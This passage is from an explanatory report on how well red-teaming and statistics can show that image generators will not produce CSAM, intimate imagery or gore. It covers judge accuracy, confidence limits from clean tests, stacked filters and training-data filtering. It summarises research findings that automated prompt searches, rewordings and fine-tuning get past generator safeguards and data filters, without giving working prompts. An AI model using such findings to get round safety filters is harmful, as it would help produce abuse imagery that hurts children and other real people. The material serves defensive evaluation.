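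Commercial moderation tools have similar problems. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared three of them with the human ratings from their study. For sexual content, 98.2% of the flags from OpenAI's tool were correct, but it caught only 30.4% of the violations. Amazon's Rekognition caught 70.7%, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct. Google's ShieldGemma did no better than chance. OpenAI's and Amazon's tools did fairly well on violence, where each caught about two thirds of the violations and more than 93% of each tool's flags were correct. None of the three could detect stereotypes, but the test was slightly unfair because two of them have no category for stereotypes.

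Some of the low recall comes from the choice of threshold. OpenAI's tool gives each picture a score and flags those above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5. At that threshold, it caught only 14.9% of the self-harm pictures. But it scores a randomly chosen self-harm picture above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more violations while raising more false alarms. A red team can usually accept more false alarms, because each one takes a reviewer a few seconds, whereas in a live service it blocks a customer. The right threshold for testing is therefore probably lower than the right one for a product.

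### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

Hardly anyone has published such figures for judges of CSAM. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a CSAM image classifier with a model card, a document that describes a model's performance and weaknesses. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and was OpenAI's partner at the launch. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting line, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on material from past cases.

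Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flagged image is therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. This higher precision helps the people who have to review flagged images, but recall remains unknown because nobody knows how many abusive images the uploads contained, and both tools may miss the same ones.

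Companies that tried the classifier early reported results that can't be compared directly because they measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence alarms as previously unknown CSAM, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall on one kind of material.

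The card's most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. An average over all images would have hidden this. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap and add that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are any better, because their makers publish no such figures.

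ROOST lists other limits from the card. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Its precision on real traffic can also differ greatly from its precision on a prepared test set, because abuse images are far rarer among ordinary uploads. Gemini's alarms became less reliable for the same reason in the example above.

A red team can seldom use this classifier on its own results, because the law generally forbids testers to generate CSAM. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* commits the company, which makes video and image generators, to testing before release only "to the extent legally permissible". The classifier is more useful for filtering uploads and finished pictures once a service is running. A developer that uses it this way now knows which kinds of image it is most likely to miss. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are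 an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that the developer can then send those kinds of image to human reviewers or build other safeguards for them.

### The attacks that nobody tried

Even a perfect judge can assess only the pictures a red team managed to obtain. Kharlapenko and colleagues re-scored about ten earlier attack methods, some with published success rates above 30%, and found they almost never worked against current commercial generators. A new automated search then obtained violations on up to 13% of its test prompts.

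If a developer had run all of the earlier tests just before releasing one of these generators, the result would have been almost perfectly clean. It would have been accurate for those tests but a very poor guide to what a better search could find. If each new prompt succeeded 13% of the time, an attacker would need only 22 prompts for a 95% chance of producing at least one prohibited picture. The search itself took thousands of attempts, so an alert company might have closed the accounts involved before it finished. But the company's monitoring would then have stopped the attack, regardless of the clean test result.

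Published attacks are a particularly weak test because developers read the papers too. By the time an attack's prompts are available to download, the companies whose models it worked against have had a chance to block it. Many researchers also developed their methods on open models with loose filters or none, where attacks succeed easily. A clean result on published tests therefore shows mainly that a developer has kept up with the literature, which is useful to know but much less than people tend to infer.

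The 13% also needs some care. The researchers generated three pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one was a violation, so the share of pictures that were violations could be as low as 4.3%. The raters also belonged to the team that had built the new search, and outside raters would have been more convincing. But the 13% may also prove to be an underestimate, because there is no reason to think that this search found everything, and someone may well publish a better one next year.

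Other gaps come from what researchers choose to study. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used only English prompts. Quaye and colleagues note that small expert teams can overlook failures that people from another culture would recognise at once. All three studies tested only images generated from text. Much intimate imagery of real people starts from an uploaded photograph, so text-only testing would have missed Grok's one-click image editing.

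### What a red team can establish

A red team can show that a capability is present with very few examples. OpenAI asked an expert on biological weapons to review pictures, such as infographics, that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made in response to prompts about dangerous substances. In a limited number of cases, the pictures were accurate enough that they might have helped a novice. OpenAI did not need a success rate before it treated the model as highly capable in biology, wrote a special policy for images and tested its monitor on 772 pictures of the relevant kind. The five open models can clearly produce prohibited pictures, at least of gore and sexual content. People obtained these pictures with blunt requests and an ordinary graphics card, so the models do not withstand even an unskilled attacker.

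Red-teaming can also show which of two systems is harder to attack if the prompts, the judge and the definition of success stay the same. OpenAI, for example, compared its two modes by running the same prompts through both and using one grader. A judge that misses more prohibited content from one system than from the other can still distort the comparison. In the study of open models, people found sexual content in 66% of one standard model's pictures for sexual prompts and in 32% of another's. OpenAI's moderation tool, run on the full set of pictures, flagged 10.4% and 10.6%. The human figures rest on 50 pictures for each model, so their margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and they include mild cases that the tool may reasonably have left unflagged. Still, a developer who relied on the tool would have judged the two models equally safe, which is probably wrong.

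Finally, a red team can show whether a patch worked against the attacks that prompted it. Kharlapenko and colleagues put an open model behind a moderation filter and varied only the filter's threshold. The most successful of the older automated attacks produced a violation in roughly one picture in eight under a lenient threshold and in none under a strict one, even after the researchers had adapted it to the stricter filter. A proper test of such a patch would also include harmless requests, because a filter can get a perfect score by blocking everything.

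This kind of retest cannot show whether the patch fixed the underlying weakness or only the examples that the engineers had seen. A red team can get some evidence on this by withholding some of its successful prompts from the engineers and trying them after the patch. If the patch stops those prompts too, it has probably fixed more than the examples. If they still work, the weakness remains.

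## If every test comes back clean, how much has been shown?

When testers find no prohibited images, they can conclude that such images are probably rarer than some limit. More tests lower the limit, but no number of tests brings it to zero. The limit also applies only when people use the generator roughly as the testers did, which attackers have no reason to do.

### The rule of three

Suppose that testers generate n images independently, each with probability r of being prohibited, and that a perfect judge finds no violations. The chance of this happening is (1 − r)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of r that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper limit, and it solves:

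(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the limit is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

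In the same way, 3,000 clean images put r below about 0.1%. On a service that makes ten million images a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 prohibited images every day. To bring the limit down to one a day, testers would need about 30 million clean images.

Under the 5% convention, a generator can still pass by luck. If 100 developers each had a generator that produced prohibited images at a true rate of 0.1%, and each made 3,000 test images, about five of them would find none. A regulator who hears only from developers with clean results would hear from those five. Rerunning a test until it comes back clean creates the same problem, so the limit is valid only if developers report every run.

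How strong the evidence from a clean result is depends on the failure rate in question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses 520 clean tests to compare the hypothesis that a model fails at a given rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur concludes that current tests are large enough for common kinds of failure but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

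### How long an attacker would need

The equation for the upper limit also defines the query number Q, the smallest n for which (1 − r)ⁿ falls to 5%. If n clean tests put r below 3/n, they also put Q above about n. The testers have then shown that an attacker who works as the testers did probably needs more attempts than they made.

At ten seconds an image, 3,000 clean tests take a little over eight hours of machine time. They show only that a similar attacker would probably need more than eight hours to be 95% sure of success. To show that the generator can withstand this attacker for a year of machine time, the testers would need about as much themselves.

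Many attackers would accept less than a 95% chance of success. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for how likely a program is to keep running without failure, as judged by an observer who started with no opinion about it. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count images instead of hours, an attacker who makes another 3,000 attempts after 3,000 clean tests has an even chance of success. One who makes 30,000 has a 91% chance.

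A developer could reply that it did have an opinion before testing, because it filtered the training data and trained the model to refuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), a statistics paper, supports using such knowledge and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This seems right in principle, but when the target is strict, nearly all the confidence has to come from prior knowledge rather than from the tests. In one version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior confidence counts as a number of clean tests already seen. For an even chance that the next 30 million images are clean, a developer with 3,000 real tests must start with confidence equivalent to another 29,997,000 clean tests. Littlewood and Strigini insist that beliefs this strong need a scientific basis, and developers rarely have one.

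### Missed violations and repeated prompts

The calculation so far assumes that the judge catches every violation. If it catches only a fraction of them, called its recall, it flags an image with probability recall × r, and the upper limit on r becomes 3/(n × recall). In the study by Kharlapenko and colleagues, NudeNet caught 24% of the violations from one commercial generator. At that recall, the upper limit after 3,000 clean images is 0.42%, or about 42,000 prohibited images a day on the same service. NudeNet caught 5% of the violations from another generator, which would raise the limit to 2%.

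The judge's recall is also an estimate, so the rule of three applies to it. A judge that catches all 30 known violations in a test may still miss up to about 10% of violations in general.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same prompt are not. Suppose that 3,000 images come from 300 prompts, with ten images each. In the extreme case, every prompt either always produces a violation or never does. The nine extra images from each prompt then add no information, and the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the formula gives for 3,000 independent images. In practice, the limit is between 0.1% and 1%, depending on how alike the images from one prompt are.

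*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, shows how much it can matter what is counted as one test. It reports no false detections among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. The components ran under three sets of conditions, and counting each combination separately gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the higher figure, which is more defensible. For image generators, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes ten images from each prompt and calculates both the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. Together, the two rates show how concentrated the failures are.

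Repeating prompts is still useful because it reveals those that fail only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five language models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), another study of language models, found that much of this gain comes from increasing a few samples to a moderate number. Testers who want an average failure rate should therefore spread their attempts over many prompts, while those worried about a persistent attacker should repeat the most hostile prompts.

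### The requests that testers chose

The upper limit holds only for the mix of requests that the testers sampled, which is its main weakness. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on safeguards built into image models, tested five models on 2,400 prompts that asked for pornography and 7,600 that did not. An automatic judge flagged between 30.5% and 76.9% of the pictures from the first group, depending on the model, and between 0.12% and 0.53% from the second. At a rate of 0.12%, a test of 300 prompts from the second group would come back clean about 70% of the time. The testers could truthfully report an upper limit of 1% for a model that produces pornography in response to at least three in ten requests for it. *InGuard* also used the same random seed for all its images, so it covered very little of the variation that comes from noise.

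Testing a sample of hostile prompts helps, but small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguard. For one request to the language model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The number of attempts likely to be needed to get a harmful answer therefore fell from roughly 3.2 million to 15. Testers who tried only the original wording would probably have seen no harmful answers in 100,000 attempts.

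*ProTIP* (2024) checks whether a text-to-image model's output is robust to random changes in the wording of a prompt, and reports the result with a stated limit and confidence level. But a limit calculated from random changes doesn't cover an attacker, who keeps the changes that bring the picture closer to the one they want.

A better approach is to test with skilled attackers. Kaur shows that a failed attack is strong evidence of safety if the attack usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against safe ones. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, a single failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary test for failures that occur once in 1,000 prompts. An attack that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence.

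Most of the published attacks that Kharlapenko and colleagues re-scored are worthless as tests, because they almost never worked even against generators that a newer search could break. Testers can check an attack beforehand by running it on a generator they know to be unsafe, with safeguards similar to those of the generator under test.

### Predicting failures too rare to see

Developers can estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use by testing it on real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with language models at OpenAI (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content, with the rates after release. The predictions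 were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

These forecasts, based on realistic conversations, were far better than ones based on prompts chosen for their difficulty. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the realistic conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A red team's success rate is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users will see, even if it is the right measure of the risk from attackers.

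An image service could run the same kind of simulation on its recent requests. However, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, and much NCII begins with an uploaded photograph. They also point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance that it appears is about 10%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. The method estimates each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted answer, then measures how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Suppose that the worst 1% of prompts each have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing the answer, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to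 3, and the method assumes that it will keep falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore produce the answer about 2% of the time, even though the testers had tried only 1,000 prompts and found no probability above a fraction of a percent.

The forecasts are useful but rough. In the main test, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The team tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and assumed that future prompts would come from the same source and that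 no attackers would adapt.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure more efficiently how likely a single prompt is to produce a harmful answer. They alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. Their estimates roughly matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

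Both teams worked only with language models, and their methods would be harder to apply to pictures. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model. No single picture can represent all the prohibited ones, so testers of an image generator would usually have to estimate each prompt's probability by counting failures. If a test finds no failures, they have nothing to extrapolate from. Importance sampling requires access to the weights and a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and a developer generally couldn't lawfully run that version to produce CSAM.

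### Multiplying safeguards

Most services put filters around the model, so a developer may try to calculate the whole system's failure rate from the rates of its parts. Suppose that a model produces prohibited content in 1 of 100 hostile attempts and that two filters each miss 5% of it. If the filters fail independently, prohibited content reaches the user in 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 of attempts, or 1 in 40,000. If both filters miss the same images, the second one adds nothing and the rate is 1 in 2,000. Testers would need about 120,000 hostile attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first case, and about 6,000 in the second.

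The calculation requires far fewer tests than measuring the whole system's failure rate directly. Showing directly that the system fails less than once in 40,000 attempts would take about 120,000 clean attempts, while a filter that catches all of just 60 violations probably misses no more than 5%. But separate tests of the filters don't show whether they miss the same images, and in this example the system's failure rate is 20 times higher if they do.

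Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would not fail together. Experiments showed that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. If one prohibited picture in ten is hard to recognise, and each filter misses half of the hard pictures and none of the easy ones, each filter misses 5% overall. Even if the filters miss hard pictures independently of each other, both will miss a quarter of them, or 2.5% of all prohibited pictures. The system then fails once in 4,000 attempts, ten times the rate given by the simple multiplication.

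OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 allow a rough check of whether the filters in a real system fail independently. Of 685 violations, the prompt filter missed 156, the image filter missed 87, and both missed 27. If their failures were independent, both would have missed about 20, and if they overlapped completely, both would have missed 87. The result is fairly close to independence, and part of the gap may be chance. But these violations came from a fixed set of prompts. The overlap will probably be greater for an attacker who searches for requests that defeat both filters.

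In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli doubted that experiments could establish how often two safeguards fail together when the required failure rate is very low. Testers would have to run the safeguards together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Multiplying upper limits also introduces an error in the opposite direction. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level, because the parts are unlikely to all be as bad as their limits allow. A developer who multiplies limits and assumes independence therefore overstates the risk with the first step and understates it with the second, and has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

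### The lesson from flight software

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA and were mainly concerned with software that keeps aircraft flying. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

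Fixing the bugs that tests find does not make testing sufficient proof. Faults that cause frequent errors tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testing can give confidence that it hasn't only if the software is run for a long time again. An image service that patches a filter after a failed test has the same problem, because the earlier clean results came from a different system.

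Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing falls to 16 days. Image services receive far more requests than that, but they are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run a great many tests at once. Thirty million images at ten seconds each take about 83,000 machine-hours, or roughly $83,000 at a dollar an hour. OpenAI's image tools make 4 billion pictures a week, or thirty million in about an hour and a quarter. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, makes a similar point about software generally, that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

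When very long tests are feasible, the weak point becomes the judge, the program that marks each image as acceptable or prohibited. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found that faster computers had made such tests feasible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. In a test of 30 million images, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images would give reviewers about 300,000 to check, which is laborious but possible. It is harder to measure the judge's recall, the share of violations it catches. If the true rate is one violation in ten million images, the test contains about three, far too few to measure recall. Testers have to measure it on other violations and hope that the rare ones are similar.

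Running more tests does not remove doubt about what the judge can detect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its judge cannot detect some kind of violation that appears in one image in 1,000. The developer should expect at least one violation per 100,000 images on average, which is 100 times the target of one in ten million. That figure would not change if the same judge passed another billion images. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that engineers should state such doubts as probabilities and treat them formally, since they can rarely be certain of any claim about safety.

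Engineers have drawn opposite conclusions from the 1993 results. Some reject failure probabilities for software design faults and call them an invitation to self-delusion. Others say that because nobody can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, regulators are right to certify software that followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views. They say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, and they object that good practice does not guarantee any particular failure rate. When a requirement is stricter than anyone can demonstrate, they say, society can forgo the system, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly loosen the requirement. They consider loosening the requirement a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

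## Does removing content from the training data make a generator unable to produce it?

Removing content from the training data makes an image generator worse at producing that content, but rarely makes it unable to. A model can often produce what its developer removed by combining what remains in the data, and anyone who has the weights can train it on the missing content.

Removing content from the training data is attractive because tests alone cannot show that a model lacks a capability. A developer could instead argue that a model trained without a certain kind of picture cannot produce one, so it needs no filter. This would be especially valuable for open-weight models, since users can leave out a filter but cannot switch on a capability that the model lacks. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers have called the approach the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities.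 Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

### Which pictures would have to go

In concept filtering, a developer deletes every training image that shows an unwanted concept and trains a model on the rest. The developer has to decide which concepts to remove, how to define and detect them, and which parts of the model to train from scratch. The last decision is easy to overlook. Developers usually reuse a ready-made component for processing prompts, and that component may have learned about the removed concept from other training data.

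A developer who wants to prevent a generator from producing CSAM must remove any CSAM from the training data, but this is not enough. United States law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two, which is called concept composition. To prevent this, the developer has to remove all images of children, all sexually explicit images, or both, and any of these choices also removes the CSAM.

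Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children from the training data because "under 18" is a clearer boundary than "sexually explicit". The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had instead trained it without the images that an automatic detector scored as most likely to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Other researchers later found that it still generated sexually explicit pictures. Creţu and colleagues recount this and say it is hard to work out why such filtering failed, because it relied on rules of thumb without a formal statement of the problem.

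Removing images of children from the training data does not help prevent NCII that depicts adults. Such NCII combines nudity with the likeness of a real person, and a user can supply the likeness by uploading a photograph. The developer would therefore have to remove nudity, which is the harder concept to define.

The most drastic option is to remove all images of people from the training data. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) did this for a small model whose weights they planned to release. They started with several hundred million images and built a detector for people, set to miss fewer than 1% of the images that contained them. When they ran it on 1,024 further images, they found no people in the ones it passed. By the rule of three, people could still appear in up to about 0.3% of the images that pass, or 300,000 in every 100 million. Even so, their red team could not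 get the model to draw a recognisable human.

Two of their other findings limit what this shows. When they paired the filtered model with a publicly available model trained on unfiltered data, the combination could produce some recognisable facial expressions. (The second model did about as well when paired with a different image generator, so the filtered model probably contributed little.) The filtered model could also still edit existing pictures, and Nichol and colleagues identified the potential for misuse as a question for further research. A general-purpose generator that cannot draw people would also appeal to few customers.

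### How few examples are enough

A filter applied to hundreds of millions of images will miss some prohibited ones, so a developer needs to know how many of these a model can be trained on before it learns the prohibited concept. If that number is large, an imperfect filter may be good enough.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on pictures of simple shapes, each a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. They left some combinations out of the training data and tested whether the models could generate them. A model trained without any small blue triangles learned to generate one, and the ability appeared quite suddenly during training.

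Their explanation is that the model needs every component skill at once, so the chances multiply. If a model has probability p of picking up each skill at each training step, the chance that it has all n skills after t steps is:

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a model has a 50% chance of having each of three skills, it has a 12.5% chance of having all three. If the chance for each skill rises to 90%, the chance of having all three rises to 73%. A developer who tests for a combination partway through training, finds nothing and then continues training on the same data could therefore release a model that can produce it.

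Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples. The models learned to change a shape's colour after about ten examples of one kind, but learned to change its form only after the number passed a higher threshold. The researchers suggest that a developer may not need a perfect filter if the number of images it misses stays below the threshold. They also warn against applying results from such a simple system directly to large models.

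Kale and colleagues' experiment with hair colour and eyeglasses was somewhat more realistic because it used photographs of faces. They trained each model on 4,000 photographs of people with one hair colour and no glasses, and between 64 and 4,000 photographs of people with glasses and other hair colours. When the people without glasses were blonde and there were 750 photographs of people with glasses, about 0.1% of the model's pictures showed a blonde person in glasses. With 1,000 photographs of people with glasses, 1.5% did. The query number, which is the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of producing such a picture, therefore fell from about 3,000 to 199.

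A developer who uses ordinary sampling to find the threshold a filter should aim for could set it far too high. Kale and colleagues also generated pictures in a second way, meant to measure what the models can do rather than what they tend to do. They ran this test with black hair, so the results are not exactly comparable with the first set. With 250 photographs of glasses, 27% of the pictures showed the combination. With only 64, about 9% did, which gives a query number of 32. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may work but that "the bar is high".

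For full-size models, the best evidence comes from Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* The ideal experiment would train many copies of a model on different numbers of pictures of the same person, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for one concept. Instead, for hundreds of celebrities, politicians and artists, they estimated how many pictures of each person (or of each artist's work) were in the training data of three Stable Diffusion models, and measured how closely the models could imitate them. Imitation improved markedly at a threshold somewhere between 234 and 527 pictures for faces, and between 112 and 241 for art styles. People's ratings of the faces of 40 celebrities matched the threshold's predictions 82.5% of the time.

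One of the exceptions was an actress whom the model drew fairly well, even though she seemed to have only 172 pictures in the data, well below the threshold. Another 12,177 pictures had a different spelling of her name in their captions. A developer who searches captions for a concept can miss pictures in the same way, on a much larger scale.

These thresholds are only a rough guide for filtering. "Child" is a much broader concept than one person's face, and nobody knows whether a model needs more or fewer examples to learn it. Verma and colleagues also studied only original training, and fine-tuning can teach a model a new face from far fewer pictures.

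### What the detectors missed

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of finding children in training data. On a set of 10,000 captioned pictures of people, the best method that used only captions found 58.8% of the children, and the best that used only pictures found 87.9%. Combining the two raised this to 93.9% but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. On a second set, the best method found 92.4%, but it was too slow to use on the full dataset, where checking one picture at a time would have taken 11,920 days. They used a faster method that found 87.3%.

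They then filtered two public datasets, CC3M (2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (34 million). They estimate that about 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, both far above every threshold in the previous section. To leave only 200, which is near the low end of the thresholds for faces, a filter would have to catch 99.88% of the images of children in CC3M and 99.995% of those in LAION-Face.

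It would also be hard to show that a filter was this good. By the rule of three, a developer would need to run it on about 2,400 known pictures of children without a miss to support the first figure, and on about 61,000 to support the second. The two sets that Creţu and colleagues used to measure recall contained 1,675 and 237 pictures.

### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues trained models from scratch on the full and the filtered version of each dataset, keeping everything else the same, to find out what the remaining pictures let a model generate. They could not lawfully test for CSAM, so they used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can affect whether the person is recognisable as a child.

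They recruited 1,135 people online to judge the pictures. Each person rated how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and estimated the age of the youngest person in it. They counted a rating as a success for the attacker if the rater was at least slightly confident.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Share of child pictures the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Query number after filtering, with prompts written in advance | 12 | 9 |
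| Query number after filtering, with an automated search for prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

*The ages are averages over pictures that counted as successes. For filtered models without fine-tuning, they come from the prompts written in advance.*

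A query number of 12 means that more than one attempt in five succeeded. At five seconds per image, 12 attempts would take an attacker one minute. Attackers needed only a few attempts fewer with an unfiltered model, so the filter did almost nothing to hinder a determined attacker.

However, filtering did change the pictures. On a seven-point scale, raters were more than two points less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. The people in the successful pictures also looked seven or eight years older on average, after allowing for differences in style and quality.

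The shift in age makes the figure of 12 harder to interpret. The law protects a 17-year-old as much as a 7-year-old, so by the legal definition the filter largely failed. But an offender who wanted pictures of young children would have needed more than 12 attempts, and Creţu and colleagues do not report how many more. Many of the successful images also showed people close to adulthood, and other raters might have taken some of them for young adults. The experiment may therefore slightly understate what filtering achieved.

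Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well for commercial models, because more images of children remain after filtering a larger dataset, and training on more data makes the model better at combining concepts. The lower query numbers for LAION-Face fit this expectation, but they are fairly weak evidence for it because the filter was also less effective on LAION-Face, and that dataset consists entirely of pictures with faces.

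### What fine-tuning put back

Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models, an attacker needed one more attempt with the CC3M model than with the unfiltered version, and no more with the LAION-Face model. Filtering still made the subjects look about three years older and left raters somewhat less confident that they were seeing a child wearing glasses. With some prompts, the CC3M model's pictures also looked more often like artwork or dolls than like photographs of people.

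They also adapted models to draw a particular child. The filter made no significant difference to whether raters saw a child wearing glasses or recognised the child. The test used only three children and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, the result is what one would expect, because the person who adapts the model supplies the likeness that the filter was meant to keep out.

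The detectors could be to blame for these results, because they left thousands of children in the training data. To test the equivalent of a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that could not have been in a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that came out in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained.

Creţu and colleagues prompted the model with the name of the character Sprigatito and with 20 written descriptions of it, five times each, and never obtained a picture of it. They then fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito and asked for the character wearing glasses, and it appeared in 87 of 100 pictures. "Gatito" is Spanish for a small cat, so the name might have helped. But when they replaced the name with a meaningless string of letters and fine-tuned the model somewhat more extensively, they still got 85 out of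 100.

One member of the team did all the judging, and a cartoon cat is an easy concept to add because the training data already included cats and cartoons. A concept with less in common with the training data might take more work. But children also have a lot in common with the many adults who remain in a filtered dataset.

If a company keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning, users can only write prompts, and in this experiment prompts were not enough to produce the absent character. The experiment used only about 20 different prompts, so this evidence is thin. If the company publishes the weights, the character stays absent only until somebody fine-tunes the model. Creţu and colleagues therefore conclude that current filtering offers limited protection for closed-weight models and none for open-weight ones.

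### What else disappears

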